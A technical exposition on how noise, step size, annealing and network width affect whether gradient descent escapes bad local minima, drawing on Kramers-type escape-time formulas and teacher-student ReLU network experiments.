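In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues, 2026), adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a small image classifier during training cut its error rate on new images from 69.9% to 62.4%. The best noise level was 0.02. At 0.08 the error rate rose to 67.6%, and with a simpler way of adding the noise it reached 72.1%, worse than with no noise. On two text tasks the gain was at most about 0.1 percentage points. The experiment measured errors on new data, so it cannot show whether the noise helped by removing bad minima or by favouring solutions that generalise better.

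Evolution strategies apply smoothing to language models. They randomly perturb the weights, score the perturbed models, and move the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) explains that this gives a usable gradient even when the score is discontinuous, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results on models with billions of weights.

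In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) used only two pairs of opposite perturbations per step and scored each answer as right or wrong. Their model, with 1.5 billion weights, improved to roughly 55% accuracy on school mathematics problems after 200 steps. It improved even though a bound proportional to d⁴ would suggest it had no hope of doing so, because it started from weights that already solved many of the problems and its loss was not a worst case. Cho and Han also note that average curvature can be much lower than the worst-case curvature the theory assumes. The improvement shows that a smoothed score can guide training at this scale, but a rising score is not evidence that the run has escaped a bad minimum.

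## Crossing a high barrier with noise

Smoothing and weak noise can move a run out of the shallow local minima that a finite sample creates. Leaving the bad minimum of the two-valley loss requires crossing a barrier of 0.808, which a run can do with stronger noise. If Gaussian noise keeps acting with the same strength, a run eventually crosses any barrier of finite height, but this can take a very long time.

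### Langevin dynamics

Chemists and physicists worked on this problem long before anyone trained a neural network, because a molecule jostled by heat often has to cross an energy barrier before it can react. Their standard model is Langevin dynamics, the continuous-time form of the noisy descent that Zhang, Liang and Charikar used to get past shallow dents:

dx = −f′(x) dt + √(2T) dW.

In a short time dt, the Gaussian noise has variance 2T dt, where T is the temperature.

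SGD moves in a similar way. If the gradient noise has variance σ², a step of size η adds a random displacement with variance η²σ². One step corresponds to a time of η, in which Langevin noise would have variance 2Tη. The two match when

T = ησ²/2.

With a step size of 0.01 and a noise variance of 20, the temperature is 0.1, and one unit of time is 100 steps.

This noise is much stronger than the small perturbations that move a run off a saddle point. Chen, Du and Tong (2019) show in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that a Langevin method, unlike perturbed gradient descent, can reach any given point if it runs long enough. But the known bounds on how long it needs to find a global minimum generally grow exponentially with the number of weights.

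### Why the wait is exponential

Suppose a run climbs a stretch of slope s at speed v. Without noise it would slide down at speed s, so the noise has to supply a speed of v + s. The probability that Gaussian noise keeps this up for a time t is roughly

exp(−(v + s)²t/(4T)).

Climbing a stretch of length ℓ at speed v takes time ℓ/v. The noise has to push uphill for longer if the climb is slow and harder if it is fast, so the climb is most likely at an intermediate speed, v = s. Gradient descent would come down the stretch at this same speed, so the most likely way over the barrier is gradient descent run in reverse. At this speed, the probability of climbing the stretch is exp(−sℓ/T). Since sℓ is the height gained, multiplying the probabilities for all the stretches from the minimum to the top gives e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the barrier height.

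Nearly every attempt fails, and the expected number of attempts is one divided by the probability of success, or e^(Δ/T). Halving the temperature squares this number.

The constant in front comes from comparing how much probability the basin holds with how fast it leaks out. Call the minimum a and the hilltop b. Before it escapes, the run visits points in the basin with a density p proportional to e^(−f/T). Treating the loss as quadratic near a and b gives

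probability in the basin ≈ p(a) √(2πT/f″(a)),

flow over the hilltop ≈ p(a) e^(−Δ/T) √(T|f″(b)|/(2π)).

Dividing the first by the second gives the Eyring-Kramers formula for one weight:

mean escape time ≈ 2π/√(f″(a)|f″(b)|) × e^(Δ/T).

For the two-valley loss, the curvatures are 7.38 at the bad minimum and −3.97 at the hilltop, so the constant is 1.16. At temperature 0.1, the exponential is e^8.08, or about 3,200, and the mean escape time is about 3,730 time units, or 373,000 steps of 0.01. At temperature 0.05, the mean escape time is about 12 million time units. The formula is a low-temperature approximation, but the next correction adds only about 4% at temperature 0.1 and 2% at 0.05.

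Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the proofs, the first complete one of which dates only from 2004, and gives the version for many weights:

mean escape time ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) × √(|det H(b)|/det H(a)) × e^(Δ/T).

Here b is the saddle at the top of the pass, λ₁ is its one negative curvature, and det H is the product of the curvatures in all directions. A narrow pass takes longer to find. If one sideways direction is 100 times more sharply curved at the pass than at the minimum, crossing takes ten times as long. If a hundred directions are each four times more sharply curved there, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as long at the same barrier height.

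The formula fails if some direction has zero curvature, as often happens in large networks. *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula* (Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari, 2022) extends it to flat minima and saddles, but only as an upper bound on the waiting time.

### Cold enough to prefer the better basin

Raising the noise makes a high barrier easier to cross, but it also leaves training only weakly concentrated where the loss is low. In the long run, Langevin dynamics spends time at each point in proportion to e^(−f/T), where f is the loss and T is the temperature, which sets the noise level.

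| Temperature | Mean escape from 0.974 | Steps of size 0.01 | Long-run share of time in the better basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66 | 6,600 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 3,730 | 373,000 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 12 million | 1.2 billion | 99.96% |

The two-valley loss is a mild case, because the gap between its minima is 0.400, about half the height of the barrier. Suppose we want a run to favour the better of two similarly shaped basins by a factor of R. The temperature then has to be gap/ln R, and the exponential in the escape time becomes

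R^(barrier/gap).

For R = 20 and the two-valley loss, this is about 20², or 400. With the same barrier but a gap of only 0.01, it would be about 20⁸¹, or 10¹⁰⁵. Noise is therefore least useful for choosing between minima that differ only slightly in loss.

Noise also raises the average loss in a bowl-shaped basin, by about T/2 for every curved direction. With a million curved directions, keeping the total increase below 0.1 requires a temperature of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, and at that temperature the exponent for a barrier of 0.808 is about four million. Uniform noise in every direction therefore cannot explain how a large network would cross a barrier this high.

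### What a long stay shows

Berglund notes that when the noise is weak, the time to escape a basin has an approximately exponential distribution. Exponential distributions are memoryless, so a run that has already spent a million steps in a basin has about the same expected time left as one that has just settled there.

Waiting to see whether a run leaves a minimum is therefore a poor test of whether that minimum is global. At temperature 0.1, the mean escape time is about 19 million steps from the global minimum at −1.024 and 373,000 steps from the bad one. A run would stay put for 100,000 steps 99.5% of the time at the global minimum and 76% of the time at the bad one.

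Watching for longer would help in this case only because we know that the better minimum has the higher barrier. The function g from the first example is identical to f to the right of zero, which includes the hilltop at 0.050. By the Eyring-Kramers formula, the mean escape time from 0.974 is therefore the same for both functions, although 0.974 is the global minimum of g and a bad minimum of f. A long stay at 0.974 is evidence of a high barrier, but it doesn't help the engineer tell which function they have.

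### When there are several traps

A loss with many minima offers many routes to the global one, and some of them pass through other traps. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, work out how long SGD takes in such a landscape. For small step sizes, they prove that the expected number of steps to get close to a global minimum is approximately

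exp(E/η),

where the energy E depends on the starting point, the landscape and the noise.

E is computed from a transition graph. Each node is a connected set of points where the gradient is zero, which can be a single point. In the simplest case, an edge joins two nodes if noiseless descent can run from one to the other. With uniform Gaussian noise of variance σ², an edge has weight zero when followed downhill and 2 × (height gained)/σ² when followed uphill. Dividing the uphill weight by η gives height over temperature, the exponent in the Eyring-Kramers formula.

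E is the minimum cost of a set of edges that gives every other node a route to a global minimum, minus the minimum cost of a set with one edge fewer that leaves the starting node without such a route.

They test this on a version of the three-hump camel function, a standard test problem with two weights. It has three minima in a row, separated by two saddles:

p₁ (global minimum) – p₂ (saddle) – p₃ (minimum) – p₄ (saddle) – p₅ (minimum).

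The runs start near p₃, which is higher than p₅. A run that goes straight to p₁ only has to climb from p₃ to p₂, but some runs cross p₄ instead and fall into p₅, the deeper trap. Those runs must then climb from p₅ to p₂, and this larger climb determines the average time, with energy 2(f(p₂) − f(p₅))/σ².

Some made-up heights show why. Let p₅ be at 0, p₃ at 4, p₄ at 9 and p₂ at 10, in units of temperature. Ignoring constants, the direct climb from p₃ to p₂ takes e⁶, or about 400 time units. But p₄ is one unit lower than p₂, so the run crosses it about e¹ times for every crossing of p₂, and each visit to p₅ lasts about e⁹. Together the visits take e¹⁰, or about 22,000 time units. If p₄ were higher than p₂, the run would fall into p₅ less often but stay longer each time. The average total time in p₅ would still be e¹⁰, but most of it would come from the few runs that made the detour.

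Azizian and colleagues ran SGD 500 times for each step size η, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50, and stopped each run when it came within 0.01 of p₁. The logarithm of the time this took grew in proportion to 1/η, as predicted. A straight line fitted to the data had an R² of 0.99, and a line whose slope came from the theory had an R² of 0.97. The times formed two clusters, which roughly matched the direct route and the detour through p₅.

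This strongly supports the exponent in a landscape where the heights were known. The theorem is less precise about actual times. Its upper and lower bounds are exp((E + ε)/η) and exp((E − ε)/η), so with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01 they differ by a factor of e¹⁰. It also assumes a smooth loss and noise that acts in every direction at every point, which excludes ReLU networks and networks whose noise vanishes at a perfect fit.

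Azizian and colleagues also show that E is zero from every starting point exactly when there are no bad minima. The expected time is then less than exponential in 1/η. When the bad minima are shallow, E is at most about 2/σ² times the largest climb that the run can't avoid, plus a term that is small only if the noise is almost equally strong everywhere. If that term is negligible and the climb and the temperature are both 0.001, the exponential factor is only about e. They cite earlier results on neural networks that could limit the climb. Under some conditions, bad minima disappear when a hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and their depth can be made arbitrarily small with layers about as wide as the square root of the number of examples.

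### Where the noise is weakest

Noise that is stronger in some places than others can reverse the preference for the lower minimum. In the two-valley loss, suppose the temperature is 0.05 in the bad basin and 0.1 in the better one. The exponent for leaving the bad basin is then 0.808/0.05 = 16.2, and for the better one it is 1.207/0.1 = 12.1. If we ignore constants, the run spends about 60 times as long in the bad basin as in the better one, because the noise is weaker there.

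Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) treat the general case in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* They assign an energy to each set of flat points by adding up transition costs, and prove that SGD's long-run time near each set is roughly proportional to e^(−energy/η). For every saddle or local maximum, some local minimum gets exponentially more time. With Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere, the energy is 2f/σ² up to a constant, so SGD spends the most time near the global minimum. With other noise, the minimum where it spends the most time depends on the noise as well as the loss, and may be a bad one.

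The noise in SGD is stronger in sharply curved directions, and it can fade as the loss falls. These two features have raised hopes that SGD escapes bad minima more easily than it would with uniform noise.

### Noise that prefers flat minima

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) argue in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* that near a minimum, the covariance of the gradient noise is approximately the Hessian divided by the batch size. They found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the two in a small trained network. SGD noise is therefore weak in the many flat directions of a large network, which avoids much of the harm of adding strong noise in a million directions at once.

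Their formula for the mean escape time is

(2π/|h_b|) × exp[(2BΔ/η) × (s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)].

Here B is the batch size, h_a and h_b are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and the saddle, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. With Δ = 0.1, B/η = 100, s = 1/2 and |h_b| = 4, raising h_a from 1 to 10 lowers the exponent from 12.5 to 3.5, so SGD leaves the sharper minimum about 8,000 times sooner. With uniform noise, the same change would shorten the escape time by a factor of only about √10, or 3.2.

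Xie and colleagues tested how escape time depends on sharpness, batch size and step size by repeating each escape 100 times, on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks trained on four real data sets. The formula fitted well for escapes taking from 50 to 100,000 steps. But the exponent still contains the barrier height Δ and the ratio of batch size to step size, B/η, so doubling the batch size without changing the step size squares the exponential factor. They conclude that large-batch training can't search for flat minima efficiently in a realistic time.

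A flat minimum also needn't be a low one. In the two-valley loss, the global minimum is more sharply curved than the local one, so the preference for flat minima works against it, but the higher barrier to leaving it matters more. If the global minimum were much sharper, the noise would favor the local one. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018) conjecture in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* that the flat minima SGD selects in deep networks are very probably global. This could be true of the networks people train, but it would depend on their loss landscapes and doesn't follow from the escape formula.

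Many accounts of flatness concern the choice among global minima rather than the choice between a local minimum and a global one. A network with more weights than training examples typically has many global minima, all with zero loss, and some give better answers on new data than others. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) studies how SGD selects flat minima in this setting. That can explain why training generalises well, but not how it reached zero loss. Noise can also keep training from reaching the lowest loss. In the model of *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022), strong SGD noise stabilises flat solutions that aren't at the minimum of the loss.

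Researchers also disagree about whether the noise is Gaussian. Some have argued that it has heavy tails, with occasional jumps large enough to cross a barrier in a single step, so that the barrier's width would matter more than its height. Xie and colleagues attribute the evidence for heavy tails to how the noise was measured. They found heavy tails when they compared the entries of a single gradient, but when they compared gradients from different batches, the noise looked approximately Gaussian for batches of more than 16 examples.

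### Noise that fades as the loss falls

With squared loss, each example's gradient is proportional to its error, so the noise disappears if the network fits every example exactly. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive an approximation in which the noise variance near a minimum is proportional to the loss. Measuring time on a clock whose speed depends on the loss turns this into Langevin dynamics with constant noise on the logarithm of the loss. The relevant barrier is then log L(b) − log L(a), and the mean escape time grows like

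(L(b)/L(a))^φ, with φ = B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2,

where h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and n is the number of directions with substantial curvature.

This strongly favours low minima, and a run that reaches zero loss never leaves. If two basins each have a barrier 0.1 above their minimum, but the loss at the minimum is 0.1 in one and 0.001 in the other, the ratios of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum are 2 and 101. Raised to the power φ = 10, these ratios give factors of about 1,000 and 10²⁰.

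We can apply this to the two-valley loss by adding 0.202, so that the global minimum has zero loss. The loss is then 0.400 at the bad minimum and 1.207 at the hilltop, which is 3.02 times as high. If the noise followed the model exactly, the factor for the escape would be about 63,000 with φ = 10 and about four billion with φ = 20, and training would never return from the global minimum.

Escape can still be slow because the exponent φ grows with the batch size and falls as the step size increases. Mori and colleagues estimated h ≈ 95.6 for a small network that sorts images of digits into odd and even, and n = 9 matched their measurements best. With batches of 10 and a step size of 0.01, these values make φ about 7, so a saddle with twice the loss of the minimum slows escape by a factor of about 125. With batches of 100, φ is about 101 and the factor is around 10³⁰. *Dynamic of Stochastic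 Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) also replaces the exponential dependence on barrier height with a power law, whose exponent likewise grows as the step size shrinks.

The experiments support the noise model better than the account of escape. In two larger image classifiers, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, though not early on. To test the escape formula, Mori and colleagues trained the small network until its loss levelled off at about 0.035, then changed the batch and step sizes and recorded when the loss first exceeded a chosen threshold. The average times over 100 runs followed the predicted power law. But the test didn't require any run to cross a barrier, because crossings are hard to identify in a real network. Their other test used linear regression, which has only one minimum.

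Because the noise fades as the loss falls, a bad minimum with a loss close to zero has almost as little noise as one with zero loss, so the bad minima with the lowest loss are the hardest to leave. Low noise can also trap a run before it has found anything better. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) studies a continuous-time model in which the noise scales with the loss. Wojtowytsch expects that when the steps are very small, SGD converges to a minimum near its starting point. With more noise, he considers it reasonable to assume that the starting point stops mattering, but notes that nobody has proved this for such models.

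### Larger steps

Increasing the step size is the easiest way to speed up an escape. In the two-valley loss with noise variance 20, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the temperature to 0.2 and doubles the time each step covers. An escape then takes about 3,300 steps on average instead of 373,000, but the long-run share of time in the better basin falls from 98% to 87%, as in the table above.

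With much larger steps, training no longer approximates Langevin dynamics. A run can then jump a barrier without noise, like the run that went from 2 to −0.42 in a single step, but it may be unable to stay in a good basin. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηh, so the run moves away if h is greater than 2/η.

With η = 0.25 this limit is 8. The curvature is 7.38 at the bad minimum of the two-valley loss and 8.59 at the global one, so noiseless descent can settle only at the bad minimum. A run from x = 1 converges to 0.974, while a run from x = −1 ends up bouncing between about −0.86 and −1.13. The bouncing run still has the lower loss, so an engineer who insisted on convergence would pick the wrong run, because whether descent can settle at a minimum with large steps depends on the curvature there and not on the loss.

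### Annealing and tempering

Annealing starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so that the run can cross barriers early and settle later. In neural network training, people usually do this by shrinking the step size. Annealing works well on the two-valley loss. A run that spends 30,000 time units at temperature 0.1 (three million steps of size 0.01) and then cools quickly has about a 98% chance of finishing near the bottom of the better basin. Getting there at a constant temperature of 0.05 would take far longer.

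The cooling essentially fixes the odds at the last temperature where crossings were still common. To do better than 98%, the run has to keep crossing at lower temperatures. If the temperature at time t is c/ln t, the escape rate is proportional to t^(−Δ/c), and the expected number of chances to escape over all time is infinite only if c is at least Δ. Cooling any faster leaves some chance of staying in the bad basin forever. With c = 0.808, the fastest schedule that avoids this needs about 10 million time units to reach temperature 0.05 and 3 × 10¹⁷ to reach 0.02. Guaranteeing that the run ends at the global minimum therefore takes about as long as waiting for a crossing at the final temperature, and setting the schedule requires knowing the barrier height.

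Tempering, also called replica exchange, runs copies at several temperatures and lets them swap places. If two copies have temperatures T₁ and T₂ and losses f₁ and f₂, they swap with probability

min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(f₁ − f₂)]).

Suppose a copy at temperature 0.05 is stuck in the bad basin with a loss of 0.22, while a copy at 0.2 has reached the better basin and has a loss of −0.10. The exponent is positive, so they swap at once. This puts the cold copy in the better basin after a crossing that takes about 66 time units on average at temperature 0.2, instead of 12 million at 0.05. The swapping rule also preserves each temperature's long-run distribution.

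This takes much more computation when there are many weights. In a bowl with d curved directions, the loss is typically Td/2 above the minimum, so copies at different temperatures have very different losses and rarely swap. For frequent swaps, neighbouring temperatures have to differ by a fraction of at most about √(2/d). Covering the range from 0.05 to 0.2 with a billion curved directions would take about 30,000 copies of the network. Real networks have far fewer directions with substantial curvature, so they would need fewer copies, but each swap would still need accurate values of the full loss.

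Neither method helps much when the better basin is hard to find rather than hard to enter. The dent in the hundred-dimensional bowl fills so little of the cube that a hot run almost never finds it, and a cold run moves towards the centre. The earlier bound on randomised search applies to both methods.

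## A small ReLU network that settles in the wrong place

The two-valley loss has a bad minimum because we chose a formula that has one. Ordinary small networks have bad minima too, even on data that looks harmless, and gradient descent can end up in them most of the time.

### A teacher and a student

Theorists often study this with two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights, and its outputs serve as the right answers. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce those outputs. A student with at least as many neurons as the teacher can copy it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

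Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a very simple version. Both networks compute

Σ [wᵢ·x]₊,

where x is the input, wᵢ is the list of weights of neuron i, wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and [z]₊ is the ReLU function. The entries of x are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each of the teacher's k neurons simply reads one entry, so the right answer is [x₁]₊ + … + [x_k]₊. The loss is half the average squared difference between the two outputs.

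This average covers every possible input, not just a sample. If two neurons have weights w and v at an angle θ, the average product of their outputs is

|w||v|(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π),

and adding up such terms gives the exact loss. The bad minima in this experiment are therefore not dents made by a finite sample. There are also many good solutions, because the student can copy the teacher's neurons in any order. With six neurons, that makes 720 global minima.

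### A thousand runs for each size

Safran and Shamir tried teachers with up to 20 neurons, and students with at least as many neurons as the teacher, also up to 20. For each pair, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random weights, with a step size of 0.1. A run stopped when the gradient for every neuron had length at most 10⁻⁹. They counted a run as reaching a global minimum if its final loss was below 0.001. No run finished with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so any cut-off in that range would give the same counts.

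| Teacher neurons | Bad runs, student of equal size | Average loss at the bad minima | Bad runs, one extra student neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.033 | not tested |

Gradient descent always seemed to find a global minimum in networks with fewer than six neurons. From six neurons upward, the failure rate rose steeply. The bad minima of larger networks also curved upward more strongly, with the smallest curvature in any direction rising from about 0.0047 at six neurons to 0.038 at 20.

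One extra student neuron helps a lot, but less as the teacher grows. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended in a bad minimum at any size tested. Bad minima could still exist at those sizes, with basins too small for 1,000 random starts to land in.

Safran and Shamir prove that the same minima exist with more inputs. They also prove that when the number of inputs is large, nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights produce these minima, so the result doesn't depend on the teacher's neat weights.

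### The six-neuron minimum

Of the 1,000 runs with six neurons, three went wrong, and all three ended at the same point, apart from the order of the neurons. Five of the student's neurons each nearly match one teacher neuron. The one that matches x₂, for example, has a weight of 0.987 on x₂, −0.050 on each of x₃ to x₆, and 0.308 on x₁. The remaining neuron should match the teacher neuron for x₁, but it has a weight of −0.602 on x₁ and 0.225 on each of the other entries, so it points about 140 degrees away from that teacher neuron.

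The other five neurons compensate for this imperfectly by all leaning towards x₁. If x₁ is 1 and the other entries are 0, the teacher's output is 1 and the student's is 1.54. If x₁ is −1 instead, the teacher's output is 0 and the student's is 0.60. To fix this, the backward neuron would have to turn around while the other five stopped leaning, but every small change to the weights raises the loss.

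The loss at this point is about 0.025. A student that always gave the average answer would have a loss of 1.02, so the bad student accounts for about 97.5% of the variation in the right answers, which most engineers would consider a success. We know the minimum is bad only because using a teacher guarantees that a loss of zero is reachable. If the right answers had contained random errors with a variance of 0.05, a loss of 0.025 would have been the best possible.

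### Proving that a minimum is there

A computer almost never lands exactly on a point with zero gradient, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that a true minimum lies close to where each run stopped. Suppose the gradient there has length at most ε, the curvature is at least λ in every direction, and the third derivative nearby is at most B in size. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

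−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

The first term is the most that the slope can lower the loss. The second is what the curvature adds, and the third allows for changes in the curvature along the way. If ε is small enough, the total is positive when t is slightly more than 2ε/λ. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the final weights than at the centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere must be a local minimum.

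For the six-neuron runs, the sphere's radius is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Safran and Shamir also bound the slope of the loss, and within that bound the loss can't fall from 0.025 to zero over such a short distance. The minimum inside the sphere is therefore a bad one. They checked all the inequalities with software that guarantees its precision, since ordinary rounding errors could have invalidated the proof.

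### What restarting costs

The simplest remedy is to train again from new random weights. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of at least one success, N must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. With ten neurons, p is 65.4% and three runs are enough. With 15 it takes 14 runs. With 20, a success rate of 6% means 49 runs. Even that is slightly optimistic, because another 0.9% of the 20-neuron runs stopped at high losses that Safran and Shamir couldn't confirm as local minima. Counting those as failures raises the number to 58.

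Knowing the lowest possible loss reduces the number of restarts needed. An engineer who knows that zero is reachable can stop at the first run that reaches it, which takes about 17 runs on average at a 6% success rate. Without that knowledge, the engineer has to do all 49 runs and keep the best one, and there is still about a 5% chance that none of them reaches zero.

For a network with 400 weights, 49 runs take very little computation, but if one run takes a month on all of a laboratory's computers, 49 runs take about four years. The success rate also fell as the networks grew, halving roughly every three neurons between 12 and 20 neurons. Nobody knows whether this trend continues, but if it did, a student with 100 neurons would need more than ten billion runs.

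Adding neurons takes much less computation here than repeating the training until it succeeds. With 18 neurons in both networks, 90% of runs failed, so it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Giving the student 20 neurons adds only 11% to its number of weights, and none of the 1,000 runs at that size failed.

### Bad minima that survive at any width

In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (October 2026), Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues constructed a three-neuron teacher for which every student with three or more neurons has a bad minimum. Two extra neurons therefore don't remove the bad minima for every teacher.

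Their networks have two inputs, and the student's output weights are trainable. ReLU outputs grow in proportion to the weights, so a direction and a strength are enough to describe each neuron. The strength is the output weight times the length of the neuron's input weights. The teacher's neurons point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees, all with strength 1. The student's bad minimum looks like this:

| Teacher neuron | Opposite direction | Student neuron | Student's strength |
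|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190° | 1.39 |
| 150° | 330° | 320° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 60° | 65° | 0.60 |

The student is almost a copy of the teacher with every neuron reversed. Reversing a neuron changes its output by a linear function, because [z]₊ − [−z]₊ = z. An exact reversed copy therefore differs from the teacher only by the sum of three linear functions, which nearly cancel for this teacher. That copy has a loss of 0.134. Adjusting its angles and strengths lowers the loss to about 0.0042, but reaching zero would require reversing the neurons again.

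Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this is a minimum using much the same method as Safran and Shamir, but without needing the third derivative, because they bound the curvature throughout a small box. AI played a large part in finding their proofs, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean.

To get a bad minimum in a wider student, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the neuron at 65 degrees with several neurons that point the same way and share its strength. The output stays the same, but the copies can now move apart, and this might lower the loss. They show that if the copies spread out slightly, merging them again at their average direction never raises the loss. The merged network has three neurons and is close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least as high as at that minimum, and therefore so is the wider network's.

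Extra neurons may therefore add nothing new. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that if a student with two inputs reaches a point where the gradient is zero and all its output weights are positive, its neurons have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. With this teacher, a student with 1,000 neurons that stops at such a point uses at most six directions, and the rest of its neurons are duplicates.

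However, the duplicates provide a way out of the minimum. Suppose the student has four neurons, two of them at 65 degrees. Moving all the strength of one duplicate to the other leaves the output unchanged, and so does then turning the neuron with no strength to 240 degrees. If that neuron then gains a little strength, the loss starts to fall. This route has no barrier, but noiseless descent never takes it because the gradient at the minimum is zero. With exactly three neurons, there is no duplicate to spare, and the loss is higher everywhere around the minimum.

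### Adding a skip connection

A linear skip connection adds a trainable linear function of the inputs, b·x, to the network's output. This makes a backward neuron harmless. ReLU is the sum of an absolute value and a linear part,

[z]₊ = |z|/2 + z/2,

and the skip connection can take over all the linear parts. The loss then splits into two terms. One compares only the absolute values, which are the same for a neuron and its reverse. The other is half the squared distance between b and the best b for the current neurons. An exact backward copy of the teacher is now a global minimum, and the student neurons in the table are only 5 to 10 degrees away from it.

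Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with a skip connection, every local minimum has zero loss under these conditions:

- The networks have one hidden layer, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss averages over all of them.
- The teacher's output weights are positive, and its neurons' directions all lie in one plane.
- The student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, and none of its output weights is negative at the minimum.

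The proof treats each neuron's direction as a line through the origin, since the reverse direction is now equivalent. At a bad minimum, the student's lines and the teacher's would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the numbers are equal, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction of negative curvature, so the point isn't a minimum.

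The theorem doesn't cover Safran and Shamir's teachers, because their directions don't lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. At the six-neuron minimum, the student's weights add up to 0.94 for x₁ and 1.01 for each other entry, while the teacher's add up to 1 for every entry. A skip connection that starts at b = 0 would therefore have a gradient of length about 0.03, and training would resume. The conjecture implies that training could then settle at another bad minimum only if the student had a negative output weight.

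With a finite data set, the guarantee is weaker. It covers only minima that are the lowest point within some fixed distance, so shallow local minima could remain. The smaller that distance is, the more closely the data must match the Gaussian distribution. The theorem also does not cover deep networks, although many of them have related skip connections.

### A bad minimum without a bad valley

Theorems about wide networks can seem to contradict each other. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) proves that bad local minima can exist at any width and depth. With typical inputs and enough training examples relative to the input dimension, some choice of target outputs produces one. For ReLU networks whose hidden layers are all wider than the input, the targets don't need to be specially chosen. Yet *On the Benefit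 of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) proves that a network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

Li and colleagues define a bad basin as a bad minimum, or a connected flat region of bad minima, surrounded by higher loss. In a wide enough network, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make the hidden neurons' outputs on the examples linearly independent. The output weights alone can then fit every example, and because the loss is convex in those weights, it decreases steadily along some path to the global minimum. Li and colleagues also construct networks with one neuron fewer than the number of examples, and data on which those networks have a bad basin.

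Researchers once thought that such a path rules out bad minima altogether. A tiny example from Sun and colleagues shows why it doesn't. It has a single neuron with an unusual activation function, and its loss is

(1 + v(w − 1)²/8)².

At v = w = 1 the loss is 1. It can't go lower while v is positive, so this is a bad local minimum. But if w stays at 1, v can move from 1 to −1 without changing the loss. From there, moving w away from 1 lowers the loss to zero.

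In terms of the flooded landscape, Sun and colleagues define a bad valley, which they call a spurious valley, as a pool that contains no global minimum at some water level. The two-valley loss has one around 0.974 until the water reaches 1.005. The single-neuron loss has none, because every pool contains a global minimum.

Even so, gradient descent can get stuck. From v = 1 and w = 1.1, noiseless descent with small steps brings w back to 1 while v falls only to 0.9975, and then it stops. Lowering v while keeping w at 1.1 would have steadily reduced the loss to zero at v = −800, but the slope in that direction is much weaker than the slope that pulls w back. About 30% of starting points picked at random from a disc around v = 0 and w = 1 lead to a bad minimum.

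Because there is no barrier, Langevin noise only has to carry v below zero along flat ground for training to escape from v = 1. At temperature T this typically takes a time of order 1/T, whereas crossing a real barrier takes a time that grows exponentially in 1/T. Sun and colleagues suggest that bad minima outside bad valleys can't attract training strongly. Given the 30%, this isn't true of noiseless descent on every loss, but it is more plausible for training with noise.

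### Theorems about where training goes

Other results concern the path gradient descent takes rather than the whole landscape. In extremely wide networks, the weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the network behaves almost like a linear model and descent provably reaches a global minimum, even if bad minima exist elsewhere. Ding and colleagues noted in 2019 that these proofs required at least about N⁶ neurons for N examples, or 10¹⁸ for a thousand examples. Later proofs require fewer neurons.

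Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers more realistic networks, including transformers with smooth activation functions. The networks need only one layer near the output that is wider than the number of examples times the number of outputs. With a suitable step size, gradient descent from almost every starting point reaches a region where the gradient is small. Wang also proves that outside a set of weights with zero volume, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Outside that set, small changes to the weights can move the outputs for all the examples independently, so if any example still has an error, some change reduces it.

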